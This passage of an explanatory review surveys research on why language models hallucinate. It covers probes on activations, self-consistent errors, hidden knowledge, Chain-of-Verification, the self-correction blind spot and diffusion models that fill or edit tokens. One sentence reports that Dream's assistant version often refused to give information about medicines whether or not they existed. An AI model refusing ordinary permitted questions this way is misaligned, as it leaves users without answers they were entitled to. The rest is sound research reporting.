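Akarlar then asked how much of the risk is visible before the model writes anything. A probe used the model's activations at the last token of each prompt to predict what share of the 20 samples would be false. On prompts left out of its training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.776 with the actual rates. In 1,000 repetitions with shuffled rates, the correlation was never that high.

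But the probe may only have recognised the category of prompt. The correlation was −0.05 within the prompts about invented things and −0.20 within the false-premise prompts. It was 0.45 within the simple-fact prompts, but with only 14 of them that could be chance. Using the individual counts to predict each prompt's rate from the average of the other prompts in its category gives a correlation of about 0.84, so knowing only which of the six categories a prompt belonged to could have given better predictions than the probe.

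Some of the signal may also be superficial. The probe already reached 0.621 at the model's first layer, which has done very little processing, possibly because prompts of the same kind tend to end in the same word or punctuation mark.

The result therefore supports only the claim that some kinds of prompt are much riskier than others and that the model's activations reflect which kind it has been given. It doesn't show that the model has an internal signal that it will hallucinate on a particular question. The preference for answering over abstaining, which Nguyen and colleagues measured before the first token, is a better predictor for individual questions, but of whether the model will attempt an answer, not whether the answer will be false.

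### Forks in the middle of an answer

The outcome can also change after the first token. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for positions where this happens in answers by GPT-3.5. They started from the greedy answer to a question and, at every position, tried each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%. They sampled 30 continuations for each alternative, recorded the final answers, and used a statistical test to find positions where the mix of answers changed abruptly.

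One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Continuations from the first part of its reasoning most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. Greedy decoding then produced the token "Mia", after which nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. When the model wrote "Robin" at that point instead, the final answers were completely different. After naming Mia Sara, the model also placed her in a film she did not appear in.

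This is one of the clearest cases for the creation claim. The model would have reached the right answer more often than any other, but a single greedy choice led it to a false one. Its confidence in its final answer rose from about 40% at the start of the response to close to 100% at the end.

The test found at least one such fork in 32% of answers to questions like the one about the actress, 43% of answers on MMLU and none of the answers about coin flips. Each task had about 30 questions. Where the test found no fork, the model usually favoured the same final answer throughout. A fork doesn't have to involve a hallucination, since it can also lead from one false answer to another or turn a false answer into a true one.

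With only 30 continuations, some apparent changes are just noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with 200 continuations on 100 MMLU questions, using Llama-3-8B and a reasoning model of the same size. The noise shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples, as expected if it comes from sampling alone. The mix of final answers still hardly changed over long stretches, which were separated by a few sharp forks. Most tokens therefore made little difference to the final answer, so the path matters only at a small number of choices.

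### Errors that every sample repeats

If a model guesses, its samples should disagree, and a program can use the disagreement to detect the guess. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues applied to hallucinations in *Nature* in 2024, is the best-known method of this kind. It groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "MIT" and "She studied at MIT" count as one, and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups:

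SE = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c. If all the samples mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. If half name MIT and half name Stanford, it is log 2, or about 0.69.

The method can't detect an error that every sample repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error. They took the greedy answer and 15 samples for each question, and counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. They tested versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

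They then measured how often each detection method rated a random error as more suspicious than a random correct answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, semantic entropy did so 88% of the time with inconsistent errors but only 46% with self-consistent ones, slightly below chance. The low score follows almost directly from the definition, since identical answers have no entropy. A probe on the model's activations did better, at 79%, so the model's internal state can contain signs of an error that its answers don't show.

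Other models often got these questions right or made different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The combination of model and question therefore settles the error before sampling. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause, but leave the question open.

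*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a delusion as a wrong answer in which the model is more confident than it is, on average, in its correct answers. (This differs from self-delusion, where a model treats its own output as evidence.) The share of errors that meet this definition depends heavily on how confidence is measured. For Qwen2.5-72B on trivia questions, it was 23% when confidence was measured by the probability of the answer, 42% by agreement between samples, and 72% by the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true.

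Even by the lowest figure, nearly a quarter of this model's errors looked at least as certain as a typical correct answer. In experiments with synthetic data, Xu and colleagues found that delusions became more common when the training data contained more false statements and when those statements agreed with each other. This suggests that training is a cause, at least for false beliefs of this kind.

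Larger commercial models also repeat errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports tests of GPT-4.1 that several people ran independently on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model was confidently wrong for everyone in 28% of the cases, and for at least one person in 50%. But reordering the answer options changed many of the answers, so part of the apparent confidence was a preference for a position in the list. The prompt settles such an error, but through the order of the options rather than what the model has learned about science.

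Long reasoning before the answer might be expected to make the outcome more variable, because each sample can take a different route. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found the opposite. The experiment used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the model. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same:

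C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the problem and n_a is the number that give the wrong answer a. If four of five wrong answers agree, C is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4), or 0.6.

Turning reasoning on raised the average C in all ten comparisons, five for each of the two models. On one set of mathematics problems, the larger model's average rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, and the remaining errors could have come from harder problems. To control for this, Althoubi compared only problems on which both settings produced at least two errors. C was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

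Many different chains of thought can therefore end in the same wrong answer. The tests covered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where errors often come from faulty reasoning rather than a missing fact. Nobody has yet shown the same effect for invented biographies or citations.

### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A unanimous error doesn't always mean the model lacks the fact. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in every sample and under greedy decoding. They then asked the same questions in other settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, Alice reads test questions to Bob, who only needs a pass mark.

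The models now got some answers wrong that they had known, and in 10% to 40% of these errors their confidence exceeded the threshold that best separated confident from unconfident answers. About a fifth of the errors began with a token whose probability was above 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B and above 0.9 in the assistant version. At a probability of 0.9, nine out of ten random samples would begin with the same wrong token. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%, across several models and ways of phrasing the prompt.

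The confident errors were also not random. Of the confident errors a Llama model made on trivia questions in either setting, 27% occurred in both, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors.

Changing the prompt turns a reliably correct answer into a confidently false one, and random token sampling has little effect. Missing knowledge can't be the cause, because the model answered the same question correctly with the original prompt. The unreliable-author explanation fits the Bob version quite well, since that prompt describes a student who doesn't need to get everything right. It fits the school project version less well, because a child asking for help gives no reason to expect a careless reply. These results cover only facts the model knows, tested with altered prompts, so they don't show how common such errors are among all hallucinations.

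### True answers that almost never appear

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) took resampling much further. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about obscure facts, such as who someone was married to or which company made a certain vehicle, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. On 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong.

They also trained a probe to judge from the model's activations whether an answer to a question is correct. When they added the true answer to the candidates, the probe sometimes ranked it above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. This happened on 9% of all questions. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge, because the information is in the model but practically never reaches the output. (Some of these cases may be luck. If the samples contain only a few different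 wrong answers, any ranking has a fair chance of putting the true one first.)

For example, Gemma 2 9B was asked to name the company that makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine called B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. In 1,000 samples, the model never wrote the full answer, "Volvo Buses", but the probe ranked that answer first.

The same data show how much a better choice among the samples could achieve. The figures are averages for the three models.

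| How the answer is chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| The most common of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| The most probable of 1,000 samples | 22.3% |
| The sample the probe ranks highest | 23.7% |
| The same, with the true answer added | 32.0% |
| Any correct answer among the samples | 44.3% |

Greedy decoding was clearly more accurate than a random sample, so the decoding rule affects how many answers are false. But choosing the most probable complete answer improved on greedy decoding by only about one percentage point. Errors like the one in the university example, where greedy decoding misses an answer to which the model assigns a higher probability, were therefore rare in this test. The much larger gain in the last row would require knowing which sample is right, and some of the correct samples were probably lucky guesses.

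Newer and much larger models show a related gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight samples per question. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when prompted with the Wikipedia text preceding it. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four ordinary questions about it correctly more than half the time, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse.

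By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, leading models like these failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts, and with thinking they still failed to recall 11% to 12%. Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages, only five points fewer than from the most visited ones, but it could directly recall just 63% of the ones it had encoded, compared with 85% for the popular pages.

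A model can produce a fact after one prompt and fail to produce it after another, which makes the prompt a large part of the cause. But the study counts a question as a failure whether the model answers it correctly in three samples out of eight or in none, so it doesn't show how many recall failures are fixed before sampling and how many depend on sampling itself. Its facts also come from Wikipedia, so the high encoding rates may not hold for more obscure information.

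### How the prompt can set the risk and sampling the outcome

A probe can predict hallucination from the prompt even when true and false answers both appear, because the probe predicts a rate and the draw produces a single case. For a given model and decoding setting, the chance that the answer to prompt x is false is

r(x) = Σ_w P(w | x) × r(x, w)

Here P(w | x) is the probability that the answer begins with token w, and r(x, w) is the probability that an answer beginning with w is false. The prompt fixes these numbers, so it fixes r(x) before the model writes anything. The model then samples one of the possible first tokens.

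In the Myanmar example, the estimated risk is 17 out of 20, or 85%. A perfect probe could predict that figure from the prompt alone, but not which 17 samples would be false. If the branches are as distinct as "Yangon" and "Naypyidaw", one token is enough to move the risk from 85% to nearly 100% or nearly zero.

It is also possible to measure how much each part contributes. Let H be 1 if a sample is false and 0 otherwise. Its variance over all prompts and samples has two parts:

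Var(H) = Var(r(x)) + E[r(x)(1 − r(x))]

In Akarlar's counts, about 55% of the variance comes from differences between prompts and 45% from differences between samples of the same prompt. These shares depend on the mix of prompts. Sampling would add less variance in absolute terms if all the prompts used invented names, which are nearly always risky, and more if they all used false premises.

That 45% does not measure how many hallucinations a better decoding rule would prevent. Half of Akarlar's samples were false. A rule that always returned the most common outcome for each prompt would give a false answer on 32 of the 61 prompts, with two more tied, so it would not improve the overall rate. It would remove the occasional false answer about Kazakhstan's capital but get Myanmar's wrong every time.

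## Whether removing early commitment reduces hallucination

If early commitment causes hallucination, a model should make fewer false claims when it can postpone its answer or change it. Left-to-right models can do this by reasoning before they answer, checking their claims in a fresh context, or learning to retract mistakes. Diffusion language models have more freedom to do this because they don't have to write from left to right.

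### Reasoning before the answer

A model that reasons before answering can base its answer on facts it has already written down. Step-by-step prompting removed most of GPT-4's wrong answers in the snowballing experiments, and thinking cut the recall failures of leading models by more than half in the tests by Calderon and colleagues. But reasoning also gives a model more computation and more chances to recall a fact, so these gains may not come from postponing the answer.

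Reasoning can also increase hallucination. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 2 70B Chat for lists such as politicians born in Boston. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the average number of correct names per question from 0.55 to 0.75, but raised the number of false names from 3.93 to 8.92. Precision, the share of names that were correct, fell from 12% to 8%. The program that extracted the names may have counted some that appeared only in the reasoning. Naming politicians involves little calculation, so the extra steps were less useful than in the flight problems.

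OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* prompted headlines in 2025 about reasoning models that hallucinated more than their predecessors. The hallucination rates came from PersonQA, an OpenAI test of questions about people.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The remainder is calculated from the other two columns. If both are shares of all questions, the remainder is mostly questions the model declined, and o3 answered far more questions than o1 did. Its share of correct answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, and its share of hallucinations was 17 points higher. Willingness to answer would then explain much of the increase in hallucinations, although the additional answers were also less reliable than o1's. Willison (2025), a software developer who quoted the figures on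 his blog, noted that OpenAI appeared to have published no further details of the test, and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

All three models reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't test whether reasoning causes hallucination. The models also differ in size and training, and a small model such as o4-mini probably stores fewer facts about people.

Later models also differ greatly in how readily they answer. Among the leading models of 2026, hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience range from 4% to roughly 69%. These rates can't be compared directly with o3's on PersonQA because the two tests use different questions, but they show that a reasoning model can have a low or high rate.

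### Checking claims in a fresh context

In Chain-of-Verification, a model commits to a draft answer, writes questions that would check the facts in it, answers those questions, and revises the draft. In one example, the draft listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. Asked only where she was born, the model answered Chicago, and it left her out of the final list.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried several versions of the third step, in which the model answers the checking questions. The joint version keeps the draft in the prefix. The two-step version puts the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt. Comparing them tests commitment, because if a model's draft constrains its later answers, hiding the draft should improve the result.

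They used Llama 65B, a model without assistant training, with greedy decoding. The first two columns below give precision, and the last gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of correct answers the model found.

| Method | Lists by profession and birthplace | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Questions with several answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 0.39 |
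| Joint (draft visible) | 29% | 15% | 0.46 |
| Two-step (draft hidden) | 36% | 21% | – |
| Factored (draft hidden) | 32% | 22% | 0.48 |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to repeat hallucinations already in their context. Hiding the draft accounts for most of the improvement on the category lists, but on the other two tasks most of the improvement came from asking the checking questions, even with the draft in view. The two sets of list questions had only 56 and 55 questions, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

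The method mostly removed false claims rather than replacing them with true ones. On the birthplace lists, the two-step version reduced false names per question from 2.95 to 0.68, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The checking questions are also easier than the original ones, because recalling where a given politician was born is simpler than thinking of politicians born in a given city.

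Checking an answer in a fresh context can't correct a model's false belief. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers if it has no external data. GPT-4's false belief about Senator Willis Smith would have passed such a check, as would the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found.

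### The self-correction blind spot

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) ran a more tightly controlled test that keeps the mistake the same and changes only who appears to have made it. In Tsui's example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the wrong answer, "The answer is 3", is placed either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. The model ended its turn without comment in the first case and corrected the mistake in the second.

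Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's turn)

Here "correct" means reaching the right final answer despite the error. A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's turn but only 20% of the same errors in its own turn has a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%.

The errors ranged from trivial ones to mistakes in long mathematical solutions. Across 14 open models without reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the trivial errors when they appeared in the user's turn, but only 42.7% when they appeared in its own. Missing knowledge can't explain the gap, because the model corrected the same errors in the user's turn.

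This is good evidence that a model treats its own earlier text differently from other people's, but weaker evidence about why. After "The answer is 3", the model's reply is complete and it can stop, whereas a user's message requires a response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the position in the conversation. Most of the errors were also mathematical, so they were reasoning errors more than hallucinations.

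The effect was much smaller for mistakes the models had made themselves. Tsui collected errors that three small models had left uncorrected in their own answers and put them in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the type of error. For factual errors, the rates were 5.3% for Qwen2.5-7B (76 errors) and 10.8% for Llama 3.1 8B (130 errors).

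The model therefore left about nine out of ten factual errors uncorrected even when they were moved out of its own turn. Tsui treats these correction rates as a lower bound on the share of errors the model knew enough to catch, since a different prompt might uncover more. They are still far below the 87% of false supporting claims that GPT-4 rejected in the snowballing experiments. Part of the gap arises because rejecting a false claim is easier than supplying the right answer, and GPT-4 was also a much stronger model.

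### Training models to retract

Tsui's results support the proposal by Zhang and colleagues to train models on examples of corrected mistakes. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in eight datasets used for post-training. In the ordinary assistant datasets, the median example contained none. In two datasets of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two datasets, which reduced the blind spot by 76% on average. On school mathematics it fell from 97% to 35%. Over 98% of the examples came from non-mathematical parts of the dataset, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without this fine-tuning.

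Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake had an even larger effect, reducing the blind spot by 89% without any training. One word adds no knowledge about the question, so the models must already have had what they needed to correct many of these errors. But every answer in the test was wrong, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that models can retract their own wrong answers but seldom do. It attributes this to the model's internal "belief", which a probe reads from its activations. A model that represents its wrong answer as correct doesn't retract it, and steering that representation changes how often the model retracts.

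This may explain why Tsui's two results differ so much. A model can easily recognise that 1 + 1 isn't 3, so a prompt or some training can get it to correct a planted mistake like that. Many of a model's own factual errors are claims that it represents as true, or for which it has no better answer. Training a model to retract claims would leave most of these errors in place.

### How diffusion language models write

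A diffusion language model starts with the prompt followed by a row of masks, or blanks to fill in. At each step, the model predicts a token for every mask, using the visible text on both sides. The decoding procedure keeps the predictions the model is most confident in and leaves the other positions masked. It repeats these steps until no masks are left, a process called denoising. Developers train the model by hiding random tokens in a text and having the model restore them.

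At step k, the model gives a set of tokens for the masked positions the probability

P(tokens | prompt, x_k) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | prompt, x_k)

Here x_k is the partly masked text, and i runs over the masked positions. The formula treats those positions as independent. Suppose a sentence has two blanks for a city, and the model gives equal probability to "New York" and "Los Angeles". If it fills both blanks at once, it may write "New Angeles". If it fills them one at a time, it can choose the second word based on the first. Filling several blanks at once is therefore faster, but it allows a kind of error that left-to-right models avoid.

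A diffusion model doesn't have to start with the first word, so in principle it could work out the flights in a connection before it fills in "Yes" or "No". *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) gives an example of Dream-7B writing about the mountains of the Teton Range. The model placed the word "Park" early, while the words that would name the park were still masked.

However, standard diffusion models don't change a token once it has replaced a mask. A model that has written "Park" has to finish the sentence with the name of a park. These models still commit, but they start with whichever token they are most confident about, which may be anywhere in the text.

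### Comparisons with left-to-right models

Guo and Tan paired each of two diffusion models with a similar left-to-right model. Dream-7B was trained further from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, so the two should encode much the same facts. LLaDA-8B resembles LLaMA-3-8B in architecture and size but was trained from scratch. None of the four models had assistant training, and all ran at temperature 0. The diffusion models used as many denoising steps as there were tokens to fill.

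The test used 5,000 short factual questions, 250 prompts for long answers, and 2,000 invented names of species and medicines. The hallucination rate in the table is the share of wrong answers among the short questions the model did not decline.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Short questions declined | Short questions answered correctly | Long answers: supported claims | Invented names treated as real |
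|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 18.1% | 9.1% | 37.6% | 94.1% |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 92.5% | 27.0% | 6.0% | 34.5% | 98.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 85.9% | 28.7% | 10.3% | 40.8% | 73.4% |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 95.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 27.1% | 87.1% |

The diffusion models did worse on every task, but for Dream and Qwen, the closer pair, the result on short questions depends on the measure. Dream declined to answer more often than Qwen, so by subtraction it answered about 67% of all the questions wrongly, compared with 73% for Qwen. LLaDA still did worse than LLaMA-3 by this measure, at about 75% compared with 61%.

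Several other differences could explain the gaps. Learning to fill in masks changes a model's weights, so Dream may have lost some of Qwen's knowledge, which would fit its lower share of correct answers. LLaDA may never have learned the same facts as LLaMA-3. For the long answers, the diffusion models also had to fill 1,024 masks together, which their developers had not trained them to do.

Some of the output was also broken in ways that have little to do with false beliefs. For example, one model named a mushroom and then explained how to find the area of a triangle. Guo and Tan suggest that such a model commits too early to a common token, such as a number, at some later position, and then has to write text that leads up to it. They based this on inspecting examples and did not test it by removing the stray token.

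Dream's long answers improved steadily as the number of denoising steps rose from 128 to 1,024, while LLaDA's hardly changed. LLaDA generates text mostly from left to right, because the easiest token to predict is usually the one right after the existing text, so it is a poor example of a model that uses a different order.

Among versions with assistant training, three of the four diffusion models had higher hallucination rates than their counterparts on the short questions, but all four did better on the invented names. LLaDA2.0-mini treated 39% of the invented names as real, compared with 80% for Ling-mini-2.0, the left-to-right model whose weights its developers started from. But nearly half of LLaDA2.0-mini's refusals contained the same phrase, "As of now, there is no". Dream's assistant version often refused by saying it couldn't give information about medicines, whether or not they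 existed. Guo and Tan attribute the mixed results to differences in post-training.

Dream hallucinates often even though it writes out of order, so hallucination doesn't require strict left-to-right writing. The tested models still can't revise a token after fixing it, so the comparison doesn't show that commitment is harmless. Guo and Tan argue that snowballing takes a different form in these models, with early errors becoming entrenched wherever they occur.

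One study of faithfulness seemed to favour diffusion models. In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026) had models describe selected cells of a table and classified 30 descriptions from each model by hand. GPT-2 went off topic or copied parts of the prompt in 40% of its descriptions, GPT-Neo in 30%, and the diffusion model LLaDA in 10%. LLaDA was more likely to stay on topic but get a name wrong.

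However, LLaDA has 8 billion parameters, while GPT-2 has 117 million and GPT-Neo has 1.3 billion. MDLM, a diffusion model with 600 million parameters, gives a better idea of what diffusion itself contributes. On an automatic measure of how well the table supports a description, MDLM scored 0.19, GPT-2 0.24 and GPT-Neo 0.32, each with the number of prompt examples that brought its wording closest to the human reference. MDLM scored lower than GPT-2 despite being larger, so LLaDA's advantage probably comes from its size. Merimi and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to diffusion or left-to-right models in general.

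### The same weights in two orders

A diffusion model can also write from left to right if the decoding procedure always fills the leftmost remaining mask, so researchers can change the order without changing the model itself. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, varied the order in two models that describe images, using 500 photographs. They measured hallucination as the share of mentioned objects that were not in the photograph.

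| Model | Order | Hallucinated objects | Descriptions with language errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimple | Diffusion | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Dimple | Left to right | 16.2% | 2.0% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA | Diffusion | 18.4% | 3.0% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA | Left to right | 17.5% | 1.2% |

Writing from left to right slightly lowered the hallucination rate in both models and greatly improved the language. If this order were a major cause of hallucination, the rate should have risen. Atabuzzaman and Thomas conclude that the order mainly affects fluency, and that hallucination reflects how well the model connects its text to the image. Dimple's developers trained it first to write from left to right and then to denoise, which may have favoured the left-to-right order. In both orders the model keeps every token it fixes, so the experiment tests the effect of order, not of commitment.

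The timing of the errors doesn't fit a simple early-commitment explanation either. Over 128 steps, two of the models fixed tokens for hallucinated objects an average of 22 to 26 steps later than tokens for real ones. In one description of a living room, the model fixed the tokens for a nonexistent clock and vase at steps 127 and 126. Nearly all the other text was already in place, so these errors could have little effect on it. The procedure fixes confident predictions first, so the model was usually unsure about the tokens it fixed late. Similarly, in the long descriptions that Zheng and colleagues studied, models named likely objects after they had run out of real ones.

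Another experiment shows that leaving an answer open isn't enough to change it when the cause of the error is present before the model commits. LaViDa-LLaDA answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions about birds in which the correct option was short and the wrong ones were long. It got only 6.4% right because it strongly preferred long options. On average, it did not fix the answer letter until the last of eight steps, but the letter it favoured at the first step matched the final one in 97.3% of cases.

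### Models that can edit earlier tokens

The missing test is a diffusion model that can change tokens after fixing them. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, describe one. At each step, the model does two things:

- It fills a mask if the probability of its preferred token is above a threshold τ_mask.
- It replaces an existing token if it now prefers a different one with a probability above another threshold, τ_edit.

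The developers taught the model to edit by replacing some tokens in training texts with random ones and having it restore the originals. The model writes in blocks, and an optional setting lets it return to earlier blocks after writing later ones.

Editing removes a false token only if the model is confident enough in a replacement. Suppose a draft dates the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, and the model now gives 2019 a probability of 0.5. If the editing threshold, τ_edit, is 0.7 (an invented value), the wrong date stays. Other details in the draft that fit 2021 may lower the probability of 2019 further, making the error harder to correct, much as in snowballing. Training a model to correct random tokens may not prepare it for this, because a plausible false date fits its context better than a random token usually does.

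On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the larger LLaDA2.1 model scored 72.9 in its more careful mode, compared with 66.9 for LLaDA2.0, which can't edit. The smaller model improved from 51.3 to 54.2. These gains fit the idea that revision helps, but the developers also added a stage of reinforcement learning, so editing may not be the cause. The evaluation includes no dedicated test of hallucination, and a higher TriviaQA score doesn't show whether the model invents fewer answers when it lacks the fact.

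Comparisons within LLaDA2.1 come closer to isolating the effect of early commitment. In its fast mode, the model accepts less certain tokens and relies on later edits to repair them. The larger version still scored 72.6 on TriviaQA in this mode, almost the same as in the careful mode. Either the edits repaired most of the additional mistakes, or few of those mistakes concerned the facts TriviaQA tests. When Bie and colleagues let the model return to earlier blocks, scores rose across benchmarks, most clearly in reasoning and coding. A much more direct test of the commitment theory would be to run the same weights with editing off and on and count false claims about real and invented people. Guo and Tan leave the evaluation of editing models to future work.

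Image generators are a more extreme case, because they start from noise and refine the whole picture at every step. They still produce signs with well-formed letters that don't form words. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, trained such models on pictures of four digits in which the top two had the same sum as the bottom two. One model drew clear digits but followed the rule in only about a fifth of its pictures. It determined each digit mostly from that digit's own corner of the image, so it had learned what digits look like but not how they depend on each other.
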